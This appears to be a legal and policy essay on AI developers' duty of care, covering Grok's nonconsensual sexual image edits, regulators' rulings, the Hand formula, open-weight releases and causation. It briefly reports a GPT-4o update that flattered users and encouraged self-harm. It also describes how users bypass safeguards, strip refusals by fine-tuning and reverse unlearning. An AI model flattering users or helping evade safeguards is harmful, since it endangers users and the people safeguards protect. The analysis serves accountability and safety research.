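Users had been able to edit images through Grok's account on X since the spring of 2025. By May, journalists were reporting that people were using it to replace women's clothes with bikinis or lingerie. A new model in July preserved the faces in the original photographs better. On 23 and 24 December, xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button on pictures posted on X, including other people's.

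According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), X and xAI said they became aware on 28 December that people were using Grok to make sexual images without consent, and began investigating that day. Grok's account posted an apology for an image of two girls who looked between 12 and 16 years old. The companies blamed "adversarial users" who had deliberately bypassed the safeguards.

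The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Canadian regulator took no position on the exact number. If the estimate is roughly right, Grok made more than 250,000 such images a day, all after the companies knew of the problem.

On 9 January, xAI limited image generation by Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. Everyone could still use the edit button and Grok's own website. On 14 January, xAI announced that Grok would no longer let X users put real people in revealing clothing, but journalists were still able to make such images later that month.

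The restrictions had some effect. AI Forensics, a non-profit, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images from the week of 25 December and found people in minimal clothing in over half of them. By 13 and 14 January, the share in its sample was close to 10%. But IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualised images even when users explicitly said that the people in them had not consented.

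A developer cannot foresee every trick that users will try, and xAI deserves some credit for responding. Its conduct still looks poor under a due diligence standard. Fake nudes were a well-known misuse of image models, and reports about Grok itself had appeared seven months before the edit button. On 28 December the button had existed for less than a week, so switching it off while engineers worked on a solution would have cost very little. The companies could have announced the ban on revealing clothing then too, and users would have lost hardly anything of value. (A ban on all altered pictures of real people would be harder to justify, because it would prevent political satire.)

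The company's resources make its position worse. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service had tens of millions of users. X had also published three yearly reports on its platform's risks without assessing Grok, and one of these reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". When the Canadian regulator asked how many harmful images Grok's separate app and website had produced, xAI replied that it had no reliable way to tell, so it will struggle to show that its safeguards reduce the harm.

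### What the regulators decided

Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found in June 2026 that both companies had broken federal privacy law by using people's personal information without valid consent. The companies argued that users were primarily responsible for the images. His office replied that the companies had built, hosted and commercially offered the tool. It acknowledged that they had since added safeguards, but considered the matter unresolved because they had not shown that these fully solved the problem. Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* reports that Dufresne also recommended suspending the tool until the right safeguards were in place, and that the companies refused.

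The Amsterdam District Court had already gone further on 26 March, when it prohibited Grok from undressing Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent and from producing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits, an organisation that works against online sexual abuse, sued because it thought regulators were too slow. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that X may not offer Grok on its platform while people can still use it to make illegal images. The penalty for disobeying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026) argues that the order effectively applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in the pictures live.

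Both decisions come close to requiring a result, while due diligence requires only adequate effort. That strictness is easier to defend here than it would be for fraud, because xAI could withdraw photo editing and leave the rest of Grok intact, whereas a developer cannot remove a chatbot's ability to write dishonest emails without removing its ability to write emails.

Britain and the European Union have not reached a decision. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that it could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images, because online safety law did not cover most chatbot content that users do not share with one another. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, says the case now focuses on whether X protected people from illegal content, and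 Ofcom is still gathering evidence. This case is the most likely to address due diligence directly, because the law requires X to take "proportionate measures". The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January, and it was still pending when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. An EU ban on AI tools for making fake nudes took effect that week, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

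### The Hand formula

Most cases are harder than the edit button, and American negligence law has a well-known way of thinking about them. It comes from an accident in New York Harbor in January 1944. A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier, drifted into a tanker and sank with a cargo of flour. The bargee, the man employed to look after it, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time to save the barge.

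In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault. He reasoned that the answer depended on three things: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone on board during working hours, because the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic and barges were constantly being knocked about.

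Suppose a developer is considering a filter that costs $5 million a year. The filter would reduce the annual probability of an attack causing $2 billion of damage from 0.5% to 0.2%. This reduction of 0.3 percentage points lowers the expected damage by $6 million a year, which is more than the filter costs, so the developer should install it.

Now suppose the developer already monitors accounts well, so the probability without the filter is only 0.3%. The filter still lowers it to 0.2%, but that reduction is worth only 0.1% of $2 billion, or $2 million a year, so the formula does not require the developer to spend $5 million on the filter. Comparing the cost with the whole expected loss of $6 million would be a mistake, because the filter would prevent only part of that loss.

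The burden includes the losses that wrongful refusals cause. If the filter in the first example also cost innocent users $2 million a year in lost time and missing information, the total burden would be $7 million and the filter would no longer be required, though a more accurate one might be.

With these costs and losses, the filter is worth installing if it cuts the annual probability of an attack by more than 0.25 percentage points. Nobody can measure the probability of a rare attack that accurately, so two honest experts could easily disagree about whether the developer was negligent. The formula is more useful when the cost of a precaution and the expected loss are far apart, as when a feature switch costs little and an attack would have thousands of victims.

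A developer's own calculation may also differ from the one a court would make. van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. If the developer in the first example is worth only $1 billion, it can lose at most that much, and the filter reduces its expected damages by $3 million a year. This is less than the filter costs, so the developer would save money by leaving it out, even though the formula requires it. This is one reason van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to choose.

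### Pricing lives

If the $2 billion includes deaths, using the formula means putting a dollar value on human life and weighing it against a company's costs. Many human rights lawyers object to this. BSR writes that neither "risk tolerance" (deciding to accept some level of harm) nor "offsetting" harm against benefits is acceptable where human rights are concerned. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company cannot make up for violating one person's rights by doing good elsewhere.

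The objection to cost-benefit analysis is strongest when one group benefits and another is harmed. A bus passenger accepts a small risk in return for the journey, but a couple who lose their savings to a voice-cloning scam may never have used the model. Putting a price on harm can also be unfair. A calculation based on lost earnings would value a banker's life more highly than a cleaner's, and it could miss the harm of a fake nude of a schoolgirl because there may be no financial loss.

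However, nobody can avoid the comparison altogether. Any developer with a limited budget stops spending on safety at some point, which implicitly puts a price on the harm it leaves unprevented. The US Department of Transportation has valued each life saved at about $13 million when deciding which safety measures are worthwhile. Even the *Osman* limit on burdens comes from a case about a man's death. BSR itself accepts that perfect protection is impossible and that conflicting rights may require trade-offs.

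English safety law offers a compromise. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel wall, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. If a judge took this to mean more than three times the expected benefit, the developer in the second example would have to spend up to $6 million to avoid an expected loss of $2 million, so it would have to install the $5 million filter after all.

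This approach seems best for serious misuse. A developer has almost no excuse for omitting a precaution that passes the Hand formula. If lives are at stake, the developer should usually take even a precaution that narrowly fails it. For harms that can't sensibly be priced, such as fake nudes, BSR's questions about necessity and less intrusive measures are more useful than the formula.

### Following the industry

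A developer might skip these calculations and argue that it did what other AI companies do. Judge Hand considered a similar defence fifteen years before the barge case. In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, and several other tugs had taken shelter. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had no working radio receivers, so their masters did not hear the warning.

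In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held that a tug owner's failure to supply radios was not excused by the fact that most owners did not supply them at the time. Common practice is often reasonable, he wrote, but a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts decide what is required. A suitable radio was cheap and reasonably reliable, and it could have saved the barges.

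Industry custom is particularly weak evidence of reasonable care in AI, because only a few companies develop the most capable models. If they are all racing to release products, they may all neglect the same safeguard. Safeguards also become cheaper quickly. Filters that needed 23.7% more computing in early 2025 had much cheaper successors a year later, so a developer that rejected filtering in 2025 because of its cost could not rely on the same excuse in 2026.

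Falling below the industry's standard is much stronger evidence against a company. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that American courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as a strong sign of negligence. One lawsuit against xAI already alleges that the company failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails".

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) concludes that voluntary AI standards already carry legal weight. It relies on the tugboat case to argue that courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not only by common practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, for example, could therefore affect a lawsuit even though no law requires developers to follow it.

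A voluntary standard can be evidence, but its weight depends on how specific it is. A lawyer can easily show that a company broke a published promise to test before release whether each model can help with biological weapons. It is much harder to show that a company failed to follow a general recommendation to manage risk. Courts have decided very few cases about general-purpose AI models, so nobody knows how much weight they will give to either.

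Using voluntary standards in court might also discourage companies from adopting them, because each promise a developer makes gives future plaintiffs something to check. A developer that promises nothing therefore appears to have an advantage. *The T.J. Hooper* partly removes this advantage, because a court can ask what a reasonable company would have done whether or not the defendant promised to do it. If three competitors check whether photographs show children before editing them, at little cost, a fourth cannot defend its failure to do so by saying it never promised to.

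## Control: what changes when model weights are released

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai offered its model GLM-5.3 as a service on its own computers, and from 28 August anyone could also download the weights and run the model themselves. Everyone got the same model, but Z.ai has much less control over the people who downloaded it.

If an intruder uses Z.ai's service to have GLM-5.3 find a way into a hospital's computers, Z.ai can block his requests, notice that he keeps trying and close his account. It can do none of this if he runs the weights on a rented machine, because it does not see his requests and he needs no account. Z.ai acknowledged before the release that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

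| Measure | Model as a service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Works until a user finds a way round it | A user can remove it by fine-tuning |
| Filters | The developer runs them on every request | A user can switch them off |
| Monitoring | The developer can review conversations and accounts | The developer sees nothing |
| Suspension | The developer can close an account | No account exists |
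| Correction | One change reaches every user | A new version reaches only those who install it |
| Recall | The developer can withdraw the model | Existing copies keep working |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an update to GPT-4o in April, outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

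Download counts are a poor measure of danger, however. The model card for *GLM-5.3* shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, but the model has 753 billion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. Many of the downloads may also come from the same few companies.

### Deciding whether to release

A developer that publishes weights can do almost nothing about a particular dangerous user. If the police told Z.ai that a named man was using GLM-5.3 to attack hospitals, the company could not take the model away from him. The Finnish police in *Kotilainen*, by contrast, could have taken the student's gun. The duty to respond to individuals therefore does little in practice, and the developer has to meet its general duty to the public before it releases the model.

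Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers should specify in advance which attackers they are worried about. The proposed profile covers an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Zhang compares this to medical researchers writing down how they will analyse a trial before they run it. This would stop a developer from testing its model against a beginner with one weekend and then presenting the result as reassurance about a well-funded group with a year.

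A developer that is unsure how much harm its model could do also has more reason to delay releasing the weights, because it can release them later but cannot recall them. Suppose it sees a 10% chance that a new model will help criminals do $10 million of damage a month. If it runs the model as a service and can fix the problem within a month, the expected damage is $1 million. If it publishes the weights and the model stays useful to criminals for two years, the expected damage is 10% of $240 million, or $24 million. Under the Hand formula, a $5 million safety measure would be too expensive for the service, but worthwhile for the published weights even if it prevented only a quarter of the damage.

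These invented figures assume that the service's developer notices the problem and acts on it, but xAI's handling of Grok shows that this is not guaranteed.

### Leaving knowledge out of the model

Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard for open-weight models, because an attacker cannot recover dangerous knowledge that the model never learned.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this with biology. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the data. For the others, a program searched the documents for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. A more selective filter passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept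 the harmless ones. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats to see whether the missing knowledge would return. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

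Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found another safeguard that helped with this, but none of their defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents. The models they tested were also tiny by current standards (GLM-5.3 is more than 100 times larger), and a very capable model might work out some of what the filter removed.

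OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company filtered out some hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. They compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not had the same cut, and found that the two did about equally well on biology tests. Halving a dataset is much weaker than removing it, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results probably depend on how a developer filters. They also think that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for simple behaviour such as writing insults. (Casper and O'Brien worked on both *Deep Ignorance* and this review, so the review is not an independent endorsement.)

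Filtering training data is as unlikely to prevent fraud as filtering a model's answers. Hacking is also hard to prevent this way, because defenders need many of the same skills as intruders. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improved it only through later training. Its score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit real software flaws, still rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Stricter filtering of the original data would not have addressed what the model learned afterwards.

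Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise. Z.ai's model card says that this ability "developed faster than we expected". The company may well have been surprised by the speed, but it could foresee that the training would make the model better at hacking.

### Training that resists alteration

Some developers and researchers try to train models so that fine-tuning cannot easily undo their safeguards. Others try to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, a technique called unlearning. Neither method works reliably yet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that people can reverse unlearning by fine-tuning a model on fewer than 100 examples.

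The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more. Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps of fine-tuning (each step is one small adjustment to the weights). An attacker might still need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break a defence that lasted for thousands of steps.

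A developer should therefore not rely on this kind of training to stop a determined attacker. It could still help against accidents, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even if nobody intends it. For example, a hospital that adapts a model to draft letters might unknowingly make it more willing to give dangerous advice.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

A refusal from an open-weight model is weak evidence of what the model can do after someone has altered it. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, so a developer can foresee that someone will do the same to its next one. Before releasing the weights, the developer should fine-tune the model in this way itself and test what it can then do.

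OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology with the use of a web browser, and another to be good at hacking.

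Overall, the altered models were less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. The biology version did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the others. It was generally the best of the open-weight models compared, but another open model came close on most tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do with biology. OpenAI released it, partly because of these results.

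This was a serious attempt to find the worst case. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the competing open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. However, the testers worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release the model. Comparing a model with those already available also measures only marginal risk, the risk it adds to existing tools, and many small additions can add up to a large one. Given what was known in August 2025, OpenAI's decision looks reasonable. The same results would not justify releasing a much stronger model today.

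Thinking Machines, an American company, ran similar tests on its Inkling models in 2026. According to its post *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company trained versions that complied with harmful requests, and four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. The company concluded that the models added no material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The post does not give the scores behind this conclusion, so readers have to take much of it on trust.

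Even a thorough test can miss something. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. A court should treat good test results as evidence of care, and ask what the developer did about the risks that the tests could not rule out.

### Releasing in stages and tracing copies

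A developer can delay the irreversible step of releasing a model's weights by first giving a few people access to the model. Thinking Machines describes a sequence that might start with access for security specialists, continue with a monitored public service, and end with open weights. Before releasing the weights, a company can also let customers fine-tune the model on the company's own machines, where it can still watch for misuse and withdraw access. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights immediately but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing.

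Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled conditions. The company said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that were critical or highly serious.

Two weeks gave the partners time to test the model and report problems, but it was probably too short for software companies to fix hundreds of serious flaws and for their customers to install the fixes. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay in advance, but a trial period protects the public only if a bad result can extend it. Thinking Machines says its own stages do not automatically end in open weights. This is a better rule, but the company admits it has not worked out what evidence should justify moving from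 one stage to the next.

Researchers can sometimes trace copies of a model after its weights are released. A developer can build a hidden mark into the weights, or an investigator can compare two models to see whether one was derived from the other. Casper and colleagues warn that common changes to a model can make such marks undetectable. Tracing could still help a developer learn how people misuse its models before it releases the next one, but identifying the model used to make a fake nude would not show who made the picture.

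### What developers report doing

Few developers of popular open-weight models have reported using these measures. Casper and colleagues chose the most downloaded model family from each of ten leading organisations, counting only models from 2025, and read the technical reports in search of five kinds of safeguard:

| Safeguard | Developers reporting it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Filtering or selecting training data for safety | 6 |
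| Training that resists alteration | 0 |
| Testing after deliberate alteration | 1 (OpenAI) |
| Staged release | 0 |
| Tracing of models | 0 |

The six that mentioned training data were Alibaba, Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, IBM and Microsoft, though some wrote only a few sentences. DeepSeek, LG, Z.ai and the Chinese research group GSAI-ML reported none of the five. For the image and video models that people commonly use for deepfakes, only the reports on FLUX and Alibaba's Wan mentioned choosing training data for safety.

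Casper and colleagues did not assess how well any of the measures worked, and a developer may have taken precautions without writing about them. The releases of Inkling and GLM-5.3 also show that practice has improved since they chose their models in October 2025. Still, nine out of ten developers reported no tests of altered models. By the reasoning of *The T.J. Hooper*, that would not excuse a developer that ran none, since OpenAI had shown that such tests were possible.

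### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

In 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, published a guide to these decisions. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that many existing safety rules assume a developer can monitor users or withdraw a model. They replace those rules with measures that do not depend on such control.

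A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release should consider four things. The deployment environment is where people run the model and under what supervision. Threat sources are the people or faults that could cause harm. Enabling capability is what the model makes possible, which for open weights includes anything a well-resourced attacker could get from it by fine-tuning. Societal resilience is how well society can withstand the harm, which improves when, for example, hospitals update their software promptly or laboratories that sell DNA check their orders. A model is too dangerous to release when the environment, threats and capability together create more risk than society can absorb.

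Tse and colleagues recommend more conservative thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. An ability that is acceptable in a monitored service may be unacceptable in a model that anyone can download, because more people can misuse it and nobody can stop them. Also, if one skilled team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the altered version, people with no technical training can use it.

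The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model if the risk remains acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. The developer should restrict access to a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. If a released model turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer cannot take it back, and the framework can only recommend that everyone else who handles the model respond.

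The developer's loss of control is central to the framework, but Tse and colleagues deliberately exclude "loss-of-control" risks, in which an AI system itself escapes human control. They found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes those risks worse.

The framework's greatest strength is its focus on what an altered model could do. Its thresholds are less helpful, because Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower they should be and leave that to the developer's overall judgement. It is also unclear whose resilience counts. A rich country with good cyber defences might cope with a model that would do serious damage in a poorer one, but the weights become available in both at the same time. A careful developer would therefore have to consider the places least able to defend themselves.

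Z.ai has an obvious interest in where the line falls, and the framework presents the company's own GLM-5.3 release as an example of staged access. The framework also describes testing under hostile fine-tuning as a necessary step for open-weight models, but the GLM-5.3 model card reports no such test. The public cannot tell from the card whether Z.ai ran one during the two-week delay.

### Whether the duty ends at release

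A developer could argue that it owes nothing for what happens after release. Nobody should have to do the impossible, and *Osman* requires only steps within the authorities' powers. Once the weights are public, the people who modify, host and deploy the model control it and the developer does not, so the duty of care should pass to them.

Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but a developer still has some power after it releases a model's weights. It can warn the public, publish a safer version, remove the weights from its own pages, ask other websites to do the same, and decide not to release a more capable successor. These steps are weak, but they require little effort, and a developer that learns of serious misuse should take them.

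Releasing a model's weights gives others control over its use, but not always to someone who would prevent misuse. A business that runs GLM-5.3 for customers can monitor them as well as Z.ai could. But when an intruder runs the model on his own machine, only he controls it. If the duty to prevent misuse simply followed control, only the criminal would have that duty in the case where the public has the least protection.

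Even if every step of the argument were correct, it would show only that the developer owes little after release. The developer had complete control before release, so it is reasonable to ask whether it used that control carefully.

The opposing view is that the developer should answer for the act of giving up control, because it chose to publish the weights, knew that it could not take them back and could foresee that some people would misuse them. Human rights law offers support for this view, since a state that helped to create a danger has special obligations, as in *Ituango Massacres*. In *Mastromatteo*, the European Court of Human Rights examined how the Italian authorities decided which prisoners to let out on leave, rather than excusing Italy on the ground that it no longer controlled them.

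The judges found no breach, so the case does not suggest that every release with a bad outcome is a breach. A developer that tested an altered version of its model, found little danger and published its reasons could also have a good defence. However, Italy could order a released prisoner back to jail, while a developer cannot recall released weights, so the developer should need stronger evidence before releasing them.

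A critic might reply that this reasoning implies a general duty not to give up control, which would be absurd. The publisher of a chemistry textbook gives up control of every copy and can foresee that a poisoner might buy one, but few people would hold the publisher responsible. The same is true of the makers of kitchen knives and much free software.

Due diligence requires care in proportion to the danger, so it does not forbid developers from giving up control of a model by releasing its weights. Publishing a textbook adds little danger and does a great deal of good. Releasing a model that can break into company networks by itself is more dangerous and requires more care. The release decision is therefore the right thing to judge, but a judge has to count both the benefits and the risks of openness to the public.

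### The benefits of openness

Open weights have some benefits that a closed service cannot match. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Researchers can examine the weights to find out why the model behaves as it does and check the developer's claims about it. Speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it. Open models also give customers an alternative if a large company raises its prices or withdraws a service.

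Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, whose website hosts many of them, used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in involving OpenAI's models. Axios reports that guardrails on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. A filter had apparently misclassified Hugging Face, the victim, as an attacker.

Nobody knows whether open weights help defenders more than attackers overall. The 2026 article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a warning by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open models with leading hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, though this does not make the warning wrong. The article also reports that early tests of other open models suggest the alarm may be exaggerated.

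AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that the law should permit the release of powerful open models by default. The state should restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that a less burdensome measure could not reduce. It gives three main reasons. First, many parties besides developers can prevent harm, including banks that block fraudulent payments and suppliers that control dangerous materials. Second, unclear liability rules burden open developers more than closed ones, because a closed developer can show that it monitors its users. Third, if the most capable models must be closed, everyone will depend on a few companies for an essential technology.

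The first step is right about fraud, where a bank may be better placed than a developer to stop a payment, but it is less reassuring when defenders have only hours to react to a danger. The second is a good reason to write clear rules, but a danger is no smaller because one type of company finds it harder to control. The third is the most persuasive, although less capable open models can still do a great deal of useful work.

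The commentary also relied on the claim that the best models of August 2025 gave criminals only negligible advantages. That is no longer safe to assume for hacking. OpenAI's models have broken into a hardened test network without human help, and GLM-5.3 beat two leading closed models on one test of finding security flaws.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would put the burden of proof on developers, who should publish weights only if they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They point out that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. But if developers had to prove every small model safe, many harmless ones would never be released, and students and charities could rarely afford the tests.

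It seems best to let the burden depend on what the model can do. A developer should be free to release an ordinary model by default, with basic checks and documentation. If a model is among the best at hacking or dangerous biology, its developer should have to show why release is reasonable. The two sides are closer than they appear, because the AI Frontiers commentary would accept, if necessary, much of what due diligence would require, namely a duty on the most advanced developers to obtain outside tests and to document a decision that takes foreseeable risks into account.

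A developer should also ask which benefits it could provide without publishing the weights. Selected researchers can study a model under supervision, and customers can fine-tune it on the developer's machines. But a hospital that wants to keep its records on its own computers still needs to download the weights, as does anyone who fears that the developer will end their access.

### Modifiers, hosts and deployers

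Downstream developers who modify a model can create dangers that the original developer did not. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, 2025) considers how to address these dangers. Modifiers can make a model more capable or remove its safeguards, and either change may make rules that apply only to the original developer ineffective. But modifiers are many and varied, so regulating all of them directly would be difficult and could discourage useful work.

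They consider two alternatives. A state could make the original developers responsible for reducing the risk of harmful modification, or it could use gentler methods, such as issuing voluntary guidance and clarifying how existing liability law applies to modifiers. They expect rules for the original developers to be necessary. Rules for modifiers may also be justified where a modifier could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

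A due diligence standard suits modified models well, because the care it requires can vary with what each modifier does. A hospital that trains a model to draft letters should check that the training has not made it less safe, which may take an afternoon. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result has made a new release decision and should answer for it as a developer would. The original developer's earlier release is a weak excuse, since the modifier knows exactly which safeguard is missing.

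Websites that host models cannot see what people do with a downloaded copy, but they can remove a dangerous model and make it harder to find. Tse and colleagues warn that restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads an altered version. Casper and colleagues add that hosts struggle to identify forbidden models among the many they host. A host should therefore respond quickly to credible complaints and look for obvious cases, such as a model advertised as able to undress women. It could not reasonably test every upload as thoroughly as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

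A deployer that runs an open-weight model for other people has most of the control that the developer gave up. It can filter requests, monitor accounts and correct the model, so it should owe roughly the same care as the developer of a closed service with similar resources.

A developer can try to impose duties on others through its licence. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering GLM-5.3 as a service. Such companies could reach many users, but they are also the most likely to have their own safety staff, and smaller hosts need no review even if they are careless. People can also ignore a licence. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

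In the example of the teenager who made a fake nude of a classmate, several parties had duties. Bengio and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making sexual images of children with AI, so the original developer could foresee this misuse. Before release, it should have removed sexual images of children from its training data and tested how easily someone could adapt the model to make such pictures. The person who fine-tuned the model for pornography should have considered who else would use it. The host should have removed a version advertised for undressing people. The operator of the website that ran the model had the most control, because it received the girl's photograph and could have refused to alter it. But if the teenager had downloaded the model and made the picture at home, the website's operator could not have refused, and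 the girl's protection would have depended on the precautions the others had already taken.

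## Causation: harm done by someone else who had other tools

If the girl whose classmate made a fake nude of her sues the model's developer, the developer has two obvious defences. The classmate chose to make the picture, and he could have used another model. Both defences concern causation, the link between carelessness and harm that a person suing for compensation normally has to prove. Either could defeat her claim even if the developer was plainly careless.

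### The criminal in between

Lawyers call the teenager's choice an intervening act, meaning an event that happens after the defendant's carelessness and helps cause the harm. Some intervening acts break the chain of causation, so the defendant is not liable for what follows.

Courts once treated a deliberate crime by someone else as the clearest example of an act that relieved an earlier careless party of liability. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), petrol leaked from a derailed tank car into the streets of Louisville, and a man called Duerr struck a match. He said he had been lighting a cigar, but there was evidence that he had wanted to start a fire. The Kentucky court held that the railway could be liable if Duerr had only been careless, but not if he had acted out of malice, because it did not have to expect a crime.

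This rule makes little sense when the crime is what the defendant should have guarded against. In the English case of *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole jewellery, and the decorator had to pay for it. A duty to lock the door would be worthless if a burglar's crime always excused the person who left it unlocked. Likewise, under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, a defendant remains liable for harm caused by someone else's act, even a crime, if the likelihood of that act is what makes the defendant's conduct careless.

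English courts have sometimes asked for more than foreseeability. In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht Co.* (1970), young offenders escaped from an island camp while their guards slept, and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords allowed the owners' claim to proceed, but Lord Reid thought the crime had to be very likely. Voice-cloning fraud would meet this test but a mass poisoning would not, so the test would excuse developers from the rarest and worst kinds of misuse. The *Restatement* works better here because it depends on what the missing safeguard was for. A filter against questions about nerve agents exists only to stop people who want to poison others, so a developer that carelessly left it out should not be able to avoid liability by blaming the poisoner.

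### Users who get past safeguards

The developer's position is stronger if its model had safeguards and the user bypassed them. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a developer that blames a user for jailbreaking its model would have to prove who the user was, that this person had jailbroken the model, and possibly that the safeguards had been sufficient. Krook thinks it would be unconscionable to let developers with weak safeguards use this defence, and would allow it only for sophisticated jailbreaks.

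The limit is sensible, but it has little to do with causation. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so developers can foresee sophisticated attacks as well as crude ones. If an expert needs a week to get past strong filters, the better reason to excuse the developer is that it took reasonable care. Proof of the user's identity also seems unnecessary, since a conversation log can show how sophisticated the attack was.

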